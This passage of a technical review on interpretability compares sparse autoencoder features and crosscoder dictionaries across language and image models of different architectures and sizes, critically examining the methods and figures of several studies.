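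Wang and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-4o the ten text samples that activated each latent most strongly and asking it to rate the latent's complexity. Simpler latents tended to match better, both in Mamba and in the other Pythia model. GPT-4o also rated whether each latent had a consistent meaning. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 usually had no consistent meaning, so many of the worst matches may not be features.

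These automatic ratings are rough. When Wang and colleagues compared them with human ratings, the two shared only 29% of their variance for complexity (64 latents) and 17% for consistency (32 latents).

Wang and colleagues suggest that complex features match less well because two latents can respond to the same theme to different degrees. For example, one latent for written works might respond most strongly to hymns and another to treatises, which would lower their correlation even if both models represented the same concept. For this reason, the researchers couldn't identify any feature that clearly belonged to only one architecture.

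The models may also represent complex concepts differently. The trend toward lower correlations for more complex features was weaker between two SAEs trained on the same model, which suggests that the measure is not solely responsible and some of the disagreement comes from the models.

Simple features match very well, but Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents even in a network with shuffled weights. Wang and colleagues used random SAEs as their baseline, not SAEs trained on an untrained Mamba, so it doesn't show how many of the near-perfect matches depend on what the models learned. Part of the average of 0.68 probably comes from both models receiving the same tokens.

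### Depth, and a third architecture

Matching latents usually lie at the same relative depth. Since Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, a latent in layer 3 of Pythia is most likely to have its best match around layer 6 of Mamba. The latent for "more or less" is in layer 6 of Pythia, and its match is in layer 12 of Mamba. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier for universal neurons, but only between Transformers with the same number of layers.

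Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three, although an exact two-to-one correspondence would predict six. In Pythia, correlations fall with depth, as expected if later layers represent more complex features.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M, which combines elements of Transformers and recurrent networks. Its results were weaker:

| Latents from | Best matches in | Average correlation |
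|---|---|---|
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

RWKV's latents have poor matches in both of the other models, while the other models' latents have better matches in RWKV. This could happen if RWKV's SAEs found most of the shared features but also contained many noisy latents. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the SAEs are responsible, and they don't claim that Mamba is more similar to a Transformer than RWKV is. We can't tell whether the poor matches come from the SAEs or from a real difference between the models without comparing two SAEs trained on the same RWKV model.

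### The same algorithm, one token later

Two models can share features but combine them in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared how the architectures carry out induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the model should predict "Lovelace" next.

A Transformer does this with two attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. One head records at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the other head finds this record and raises the score of "Lovelace".

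Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues traced the information with path patching. They ran the model on one sequence, replaced a single internal quantity with its value from a slightly different sequence, and measured the effect on the score of the correct token. They used 128 random sequences for each condition:

1. They replaced the state of each layer just before the repeated token. In layer 17, this lowered the correct score by 8 to 10 points. The effect in every other layer was much smaller, at most about 2 points.
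2. They then replaced the input to layer 17's state at individual positions. Only the token after the pair had a large effect, lowering the score by 9 to 17 points. In the example, this token is "wrote".
3. Finally, they replaced what the convolution received from each token of the pair. Both tokens mattered, which shows that the convolution combines them.

Mamba and the Transformer therefore both store the pair and retrieve it when its first token appears again. But Mamba stores it one token later, at "wrote" instead of "Lovelace". Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw the same delay in an early test on sentences like "Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", where the model has to predict "Brandon". Mamba could in principle store the information immediately, and they don't know why it doesn't.

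Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) independently found the same delay in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the correct next token is 3 because 3 followed C earlier. To trace the information, they corrupted the relevant letter, then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Transformers stored the link between C and 3 at the 3. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task at least partly, the convolution moved the information to the next letter, F.

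Mamba's design doesn't require the delay. Arora and colleagues also created a task in which the two related items need not be next to each other. Without the convolution, Mamba still learned this task and stored the link at the value, as a Transformer does, but it couldn't learn the simpler task. How a model implements induction can therefore depend on both its components and its task, even when the general algorithm is the same.

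### Does 99.98% of Mamba align with Pythia?

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues, September 2026) reports far more agreement than Wang and colleagues found. The paper compares one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one of Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and concludes that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align strongly with latents in Pythia.

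For each latent, they recorded only whether it was active on a token, not how strongly. They then measured the overlap between a Mamba latent m and a Pythia latent p with the Jaccard similarity:

J(m, p) = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

J is 1 if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they are never active together. For each of the 12,288 Mamba latents, Nagaraj and colleagues took the highest J among 32,768 Pythia latents. These maximum values ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. They called a Mamba latent "aligned" if its maximum was above 0.35, and 12,285 latents were.

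A J of 0.35 is not close agreement. At that level, two latents that are each active on 1,000 tokens would share about 519 of them. Even at the highest J in the study, they would share only about 583. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing the range of results, and a cut-off of 0.42 would have made the aligned share zero. They call their categories descriptive, not absolute standards.

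The study also has no chance baseline, and the significance of a J of 0.35 depends on how often the latents are active. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 1% of tokens would have an expected J of only 0.005, so 0.35 would be strong evidence of a relationship. If each were active on 52% of tokens, however, their expected J would be 0.35. A Pythia latent that was active on every token could score even higher, because its J with any Mamba latent would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba latent was active, whatever that latent represented.

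Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their latents are active, so we can't tell which case applies. But nearly every latent in their study has a best overlap between 0.35 and 0.41, which is a suspiciously narrow range. An SAE normally has some latents that respond to a single token, which should match almost perfectly, and some noisy ones that should hardly match at all. Wang and colleagues found both kinds in an earlier comparison of Pythia with the same Mamba model. An SAE that isn't very sparse could explain the narrow range.

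The 99.98% figure therefore means only that nearly all the best overlaps fell in the upper part of a low, narrow range, not that the two models share nearly all their features.

Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the few latents below their cut-off. One Mamba latent responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba has to combine unrelated formatting details because its state has a fixed size. However, the Pythia SAE had almost three times as many latents, and larger SAEs tend to have more specific ones. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and present their explanation only as a hypothesis. Testing it would require SAEs of equal size on both models and many more than one pair of latents.

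## Features in models of different sizes

Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are about the same size. A model with several times as many parameters usually predicts text better than a smaller one. It could keep all the smaller model's features and add new ones, or it could reorganise them, for example by splitting broad features into more specific ones. If larger models mostly keep the features of smaller ones, researchers can use less compute by studying small models and expect much of what they find to apply to larger ones.

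### How matched latents are arranged

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares SAEs from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, from the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and from several pairs of models of the same size. It tests whether matching latents are arranged in the same way. For example, the decoder vectors for "January" and "February" might lie close together in both models, even if the two activation spaces have unrelated coordinates.

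They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent in one with the most strongly correlated latent in the other. After filtering the pairs, they compared the decoder vectors with two measures:

- **SVCCA** keeps the main directions of each set of vectors and finds the weighted combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the two models. The score is the average of these correlations.
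- **RSA** takes the distance between every two latents in one model and the distance between their partners in the other. The score is the correlation between the two rankings of distances.

Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the pairs were shuffled at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Both results are far above chance, but an RSA of 0.195 means that the ranking of distances in one model explains only about 4% of the variance in the other model's ranking. SVCCA is a looser test because it can stretch and skew one space to fit the other.

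Middle layers were the most similar. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M were most like layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M. The last layer of the smaller model was most like the later layers of the larger one. The first layer of each model had no significant similarity to any layer of the other.

Lan and colleagues also compared latents on particular topics. They made a list of words for each topic and selected latents that had one of the words among their five most strongly activating tokens. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M:

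| Topic | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The highest RSA was 0.76, for the names of months, while shuffled pairs scored 0.00 on every topic. Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, which are about the same size, had SVCCA scores of 0.30 to 0.66 on the six topics in the table, compared with 0.06 to 0.17 after shuffling. Only countries didn't differ significantly from the baseline.

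The topics are lists of words. Of the 24 "emotion" latents in Pythia-70M, four responded to "free" and four to "pain". The table is therefore good evidence that the two models arrange the latents for certain words similarly, but weaker evidence that they do so for abstract concepts.

### What the filters remove

Lan and colleagues removed most pairs before computing these scores. They dropped latents whose top tokens included punctuation, spaces or the end of a text, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. They also dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1.

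They report that 10–30% of pairs usually survived, and typically 20%. Their counts for individual Pythia layers are somewhat lower, averaging 13% of the 32,768 latents and ranging from 6% to 23%. For Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the average was 18% of 16,384 latents. In the two Pythia layers in the table above, 4,796 latents (15%) survived. A high score therefore describes how a small, selected part of the dictionary is arranged.

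The filters can also change the scores a lot. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead made no difference.

A reasonable argument for leaving out punctuation is that a model can collect information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark. Two latents might therefore both be active on "!" while one represents names and the other represents food. For the same reason, however, the filter may remove some of the more complex features, which the two models might well share.

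The share of surviving pairs is a poor estimate of how many features the models have in common. Only about half the pairs survived when Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with a fine-tuned version of itself. They also used very little text. For the Pythia models they used 30,000 tokens, with 16 active latents per token, so the average latent was active only about 15 times, which is too few to match rare latents reliably.

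Differences between SAEs can affect similarity scores more than model size does. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size and closely related, but SVCCA between them was only 0.3, with 7% of pairs remaining after filtering. Their SAEs were of different types and had different numbers of latents. The comparison also used a late layer, where scores were generally lower.

The method can't show whether larger models split features. Suppose Pythia-160M has three specific latents in place of one general latent in Pythia-70M. If the search starts from the smaller model, it finds only one of the three. If it starts from the larger model, all three may have the same partner, and the filter would then remove them. Lan and colleagues conclude only that some parts of the dictionaries are similar.

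### Mapping activations between sizes

Another approach is to train one SAE and carry its latents over to a model of a different size, which avoids the differences between two separately trained SAEs. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair they fitted two maps between the residual streams at one layer of each model:

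T↑(h) = P↑h + b↑ (from small to large),  T↓(h) = P↓h + b↓ (from large to small)

Training minimised the error of each map's predictions. It also included a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other.

Chen and colleagues first tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, mapping the result, and finishing with the later layers of the other. These are the prediction losses, where lower is better:

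| Model pair | Small model alone | Large, then small | Large model alone | Small, then large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

If the larger model had kept all the smaller one's features as directions at the chosen layer, a good linear map from the larger model to the smaller one should make "large, then small" about as good as the small model alone. It was worse by 0.21 to 0.61, so the larger models seem to keep much of the information, but not all of it, in a form that a linear map can recover. Chen and colleagues didn't fit maps between models of the same size trained from different seeds, so we can't tell how much of this loss comes from the difference in size.

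They then transferred whole SAEs from the small model to the larger one. T↓ maps the larger model's activation into the small model's activation space, the small model's SAE reconstructs it, and T↑ maps the reconstruction back. Because T↓ and T↑ are linear apart from a constant, these steps together are equivalent to a single SAE on the larger model. Its encoder matrix is W_e P↓, and each decoder vector d_i becomes P↑d_i.

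| Model pair | Explained variance, small | Explained variance, large | Loss added by SAE, small | Loss added by maps alone, large | Loss added by transferred SAE, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 83% | 48% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 89% | 61% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 79% | 58% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs explain much less variance than they did in their own models. Chen and colleagues point out that a transferred SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. This limit can't be the main problem for Pythia and GPT-2, because mapping the activations down and back up without an SAE adds little loss. The transferred GPT-2 SAE adds 0.96 to the loss, eight times as much as the maps and the original SAE add separately. The mapped activations probably contain information from the larger model that the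 small model's SAE never learned to represent.

For Gemma, the transferred SAE adds only slightly more loss than the maps and the original SAE combined. Gemma's features may have transferred better, but its original SAE was already the least accurate of the three, so it had less accuracy to lose.

The transferred latents are still a useful starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues continued training a transferred SAE on Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from random weights. The transferred SAE's decoder vectors also turned less during training, which suggests that many of them already pointed in useful directions.

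### Which features transfer

To compare individual latents, Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the score of the token that actually came next. They then correlated this product between the small model and the larger one. The correlation is high only if the latent is active on similar text in both models and has a similar effect on their predictions.

To divide the latents into structural and semantic ones, they had Gemma 2 9B rewrite each test sentence five times with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent for the last comma in a list is active on both versions, so it counts as structural, while a latent for food is active only on the first and counts as semantic.

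Chen and colleagues found that structural latents transferred fairly consistently between models of different sizes. Semantic latents were more divided, with many transferring very well and many very poorly. They studied this mainly in GPT-2 and found a similar pattern in Pythia and Gemma.

Frequency may explain this better than meaning does. Structural latents tend to be active more often, and training the maps to reduce average error favours directions that matter on many tokens. The categories are also rough. For example, a latent that responds only to "But" counts as structural because the rewriting leaves such words unchanged.

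A feature can also fail to transfer even though the larger model has it. Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust its activations along them. A Greek vector computed in Gemma 2 9B made that model answer in Greek on 87% of prompts, but one transferred from Gemma 2 2B did so on only 4%. For German, the figures were 85% and 83%. Gemma 2 9B can represent Greek, so the failure must come from the map between the two models. Chen and colleagues trained the map on web text that is mostly English, and found that vectors for more common languages generally transferred better.

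Some features with specialised roles kept those roles when transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Like the entropy neurons that Gurnee and colleagues had found, two latents in GPT-2 small had a large effect on the residual stream but almost no direct effect on token scores, and both kept these properties after transfer. Another latent made an attention head focus on the first token of the text, which effectively switches the head off. It did the same to one head in GPT-2 medium but had the opposite effect on another, so a feature can keep its role in a larger model and also gain new effects there.

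### What larger models add

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific semantic features, while the core features of language stay similar. Their experiments don't test this directly. They started with the smaller model's SAE, so they couldn't find features that exist only in the larger model.

The mathematical model of Dravid and colleagues predicts something similar for neurons. As a network grows, the limit r₀ rises, so every feature that already had a fairly clean neuron gets a cleaner one, and features further down the ranking get clean neurons for the first time. Larger models should therefore have matching neurons for rarer and more specialised features.

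Matching neurons shift towards code and mathematics in larger models, which fits this prediction. Dravid and colleagues measured this in Pythia by finding the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matching neuron and comparing how often each kind of text appeared in them with how common it is in the data. The share of general prose and conversation declined as models grew, and neurons without a match showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code.

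The total number of matching neurons grows with model size, so the declining share of prose doesn't mean that larger models lose features for prose. Dravid and colleagues only matched models of similar size, and didn't check whether a particular neuron in a small Pythia model has a counterpart in a large one. Their results are consistent with the idea that larger models keep the features of smaller ones and add more, but don't confirm it.

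A larger SAE can make it look as if a model has more features, even when the model stays the same. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. Many features of the small SAEs also appeared in all the larger ones, and the larger SAEs added less common features. They argue that SAE features are more stable across dictionary sizes than the usual emphasis on feature splitting suggests.

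This complicates comparisons between model sizes. If the larger model also gets a larger SAE, the SAE may account for some of the extra features. If both models get SAEs of the same size, the larger model's SAE may have to leave out more features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the number of features found grew with model size across four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. However, the number of latents that could be active at once also increased with model width, which might explain part of the growth.

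### Does sharing fall with size?

The share of matching neurons tends to fall as models grow, but this is weak evidence that larger models have fewer features in common. Pythia-160M's low share of universal neurons suggests that size isn't the only influence on the share. In Dravid and colleagues' model, the share falls even though the networks have all their features in common.

Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama 3 8B is low compared with results for some smaller models, but their SAEs were also larger and their matching test was stricter, so the difference may not be due to model size.

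The choice of layer can make an even bigger difference. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of features that recurred across seeds ranged from about 6% to 74% depending on the model and layer, even though the SAE training settings were the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally become more stable in deeper layers, while some SAEs on Pythia do not. Comparing one layer from a small model with one from a large model is therefore not enough to establish a trend across model sizes.

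Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, with 16 latents for every dimension of the residual stream and 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as stable if both of the other SAEs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

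| Model | Latents | SAE training tokens | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 500 million | 56.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 500 million | 57.2% |

The share does not clearly decline with model size. It is lowest for Pythia-410M, but that model's SAEs had half as much training as those of the smaller Pythia models, and stability generally rose with training. GPT-2 small is much smaller than Pythia-410M but has almost the same share, and its SAEs had the same amount of training.

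The same properties seem to make a latent stable in models of different sizes. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict stability in Pythia-70M from six statistics, including how often a latent is active and how close it is to its neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-410M, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time. A classifier trained on Pythia-410M itself did so 83% of the time. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor, and latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

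These results concern how reliably SAEs find features in one model, and they don't show whether two larger models share more features than two smaller ones. Wang and colleagues did compare this, and found that changing the model's seed lowered the average best correlation by 0.081 for Pythia-160M but by only 0.031 for Pythia-2.8B, beyond the loss from retraining the SAEs. This comparison covers only one pair of sizes, but it suggests that models may share more SAE features as they grow, even while the share of matching neurons falls.

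## One dictionary trained on several model families

Most of the comparisons above used a separate SAE for each model and matched the latents afterwards. Much of the mismatch came from the SAEs, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba. Training one dictionary on several models at once avoids the matching step, because latent 500 in one model is latent 500 in all of them. But the training method then affects how many latents look shared.

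### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder in a research note that they described as preliminary. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and rebuilds the activations of two or more models at once. The models receive the same text, and each latent has a single activation that depends on all of them. For models A and B with activation vectors a^A and a^B, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the activation of latent j as

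f_j = ReLU(e_j^A · a^A + e_j^B · a^B + b_j)

where e_j^A and e_j^B are the latent's two encoder vectors and b_j is a constant. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

a^A ≈ c^A + Σ_j f_j d_j^A,  a^B ≈ c^B + Σ_j f_j d_j^B

The two decoder vectors can point in unrelated directions and even have different numbers of dimensions, so the models don't need a common coordinate system. In the original version, training minimises

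loss = (squared error in A) + (squared error in B) + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, and ‖d‖ is the length (norm) of a vector. The penalty multiplies activations by decoder vector lengths because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

Because both models share the activation f_j by design, it can't show whether they agree. Researchers look at the decoder vectors instead. If a latent is useful only for rebuilding A, its decoder vector for B should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

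R_j = ‖d_j^A‖ / (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the latent is shared, a value near 1 that it is exclusive to A, and a value near 0 that it is exclusive to B. Researchers choose the cut-offs here too. One team, whose work on chat models is described below, called a latent shared if its shorter decoder vector was at least 80% as long as the longer one, and exclusive if it was at most 20% as long. Another team used a single cut-off of 60%. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 and 0.5 would be exclusive under the second rule and neither shared nor exclusive under the first.

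### Why joint training favours shared latents

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and a shared latent reduces the error in two models instead of one. Suppose a latent for a concept found in both models would reduce each model's error by 1, while a latent for a concept found only in model A would reduce A's error by 1.5. If the crosscoder has room for only one more latent, it does better with the shared concept, which reduces the total error by 2, even though the other concept would reduce A's error more.

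In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this bias in artificial data whose true concepts they knew. The crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

They also trained an ordinary crosscoder on two real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and picked out the 500 latents most biased towards each. Even these latents weren't fully exclusive to one model. The average relative decoder norm of the Llama latents was 0.89, so their decoder vectors for Qwen were about an eighth as long as those for Llama. For the Qwen latents, the decoder vectors for Llama were about a fifth as long as those for Qwen.

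### How an L1 penalty can hide sharing

The L1 penalty creates the opposite bias. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which Google made by training the base model further on conversations. They describe two ways a concept that both models represent can look exclusive to the chat model.

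In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a decoder vector that would have been useful. Say that a concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the latent rebuilds it with strength r, that model's part of the loss is

(strength − r)² + λr

This is lowest when r equals the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the latent rebuilds the concept with strength 1.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The latent therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is present in the base model at a fifth of the strength.

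In latent decoupling, two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. A shared latent with an activation of 3 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two exclusive latents that are always active together, each with an activation of 3 and one decoder vector of length 1, have a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

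Minder and colleagues devised a test for these errors, called latent scaling. They took a latent's contribution to the chat model, f_j d_j^chat, and found the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations:

β_j^base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j d_j^chat − a^base‖²

They calculated β_j^chat in the same way and divided the first number by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To tell the two errors apart, they repeated the calculation on two parts of the base activations. Shrinkage would show up in the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, and decoupling would show up in the part it had reconstructed.

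Most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Most of its apparently exclusive latents passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, and representing one concept with two latents uses two of the limited number that can be active.

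In a second experiment, Minder and colleagues tested whether the exclusive latents explain how the chat model behaves. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most exclusive and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

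Removing the L1 penalty does not remove the first bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders also used BatchTopK but still learned exclusive concepts late. The number of exclusive latents is also a poor estimate of the number of exclusive concepts. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several concepts.

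### A dense model and a mixture of experts

A base model and its chat version start from the same weights, so they probably share most of their features. Comparing models trained separately is harder. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of several smaller networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

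Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. Of its 23,076 classified latents, 18,940 (82%) were shared, 3,226 (14%) were exclusive to the dense model and 910 (4%) were exclusive to the mixture of experts. They conclude that a mixture of experts learns fewer features of its own than a dense model, and that these are more specialised.

These numbers depend heavily on the crosscoder's setup. An ordinary crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular, which Chaudhari and colleagues took as a sign that it overestimated sharing. However, even a perfectly shared feature could have perpendicular decoder vectors, because the coordinates of two separately trained models need not correspond.

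To correct the supposed overestimate, they designated some latents in advance as shared and gave each of these the same decoder vector in both models. This makes sense for a model and its chat version, which have nearly the same coordinates, but there is no reason to expect a feature to point in the same direction in two unrelated models. They penalised the shared latents 0.7 times as strongly as the others, because a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, which had worked for chat models, gave poor reconstructions.

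The 82% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the two architectures share. The difference between 3,226 and 910 is more interesting because the same crosscoder produced both numbers. But Chaudhari and colleagues didn't examine what the latents represent. A comparison of two dense models would also be needed to show how large a difference can arise by chance.

### Shared dictionaries for image models

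An ordinary crosscoder combines the models' activations before computing its latents, so it can't show whether each model would activate the same latents alone. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder as well as its own decoder. At each training step, they picked one model i at random, encoded its activations as a sparse vector z^(i), and used this vector to rebuild the activations of every model:

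loss = Σ_j ‖a^(j) − D^(j) z^(i)‖

Here D^(j) is the decoder for model j. Latents are most useful under this loss if one model's activations help to predict the others'.

The researchers trained 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models. ViT had been trained to classify labelled images, SigLIP to match images with captions, and DINOv2 to find structure in unlabelled images. The researchers measured how evenly each latent's activations were spread across the models by calculating their entropy, scaled so that 1 means the latent was active equally often in all three. More than 1,000 latents, or about one in six, scored at or near 1. Another group scored around 0.6, which is roughly the value for a latent active equally often in two models and never in the third.

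Equal frequency is weak evidence of a shared concept, because a latent could be active on a thousand image patches in each model without any patch in common. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a latent active in one model was active on the same patch in the other two. This happened in 27% of cases for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most important latents, the rate was between 50% and 80%.

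Latents that were often active in all three models at once also tended to contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation arises because both measures rise with how often a latent is active. But the result agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the SAE latents most likely to recur across seeds also matter most for reconstruction.

Thasarathan and colleagues then compared the shared dictionary with an ordinary SAE for each model. Only 38% of the latents for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model can also learn many different latents, so the low percentages don't necessarily mean that the shared dictionary found anything new.

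Some latents were active only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, to the camera's angle and to the corners of box-shaped objects. DINOv2 is trained to represent different views of an image consistently, which could explain why it has features for perspective.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) tried a related method for dividing the dictionary into shared and private parts automatically. They trained an SAE on the same three kinds of image model and gave each latent an adjustable gate that sends it to a shared decoder, to a private decoder for each model, or partly to both. The two parts together explained 0.60 of the variance, while the shared part alone explained 0.54 and the private part alone 0.11.

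The training loss rewards only the shared part for reconstructing the activations on its own. The 0.54 therefore measures how much Zhu and Luo could fit into the shared part by encouraging it, and doesn't establish that 90% of what these models represent is shared.

### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to build a common dictionary for language models. The researchers used four base models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. These models tokenize text differently, so the researchers split each text into short stretches that ended at a token boundary in all four models, and recorded each model's activation at the end of every stretch.

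Each model has its own encoder, which gives every latent in the common dictionary an activation. The method then keeps 128 latents. In half of the training steps, it divides each model's vector of latent activations by the vector's length, so that a model with large activations does not dominate the choice. It then adds the four vectors and keeps the latents with the highest totals. In the other half, it chooses latents using only one model, picked at random, so that researchers can later use the dictionary without running all four models.

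All four models use the chosen latents, but each keeps its own activation for them. Each model's decoder then has to rebuild that model's activations from its own latents and also from those of each other model. Apart from a small term that prevents latents from falling out of use, the loss is

loss = (average error when each model rebuilds itself) + (average error when one model's latents rebuild another)

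*SPARC* (2025) has the same two kinds of error in its loss and also makes all the models use the same latents, but it discards the size of the activations. Ognev and colleagues compared the methods on the same four models, choosing latents from one model at a time wherever the method allowed it. These are the shares of variance explained:

| Method | Mean | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
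| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 |

SharedSAE explains nearly 97% as much variance as the separate SAEs. When its reconstructions replaced the models' activations, the models predicted text almost as well as with reconstructions from the separate SAEs.

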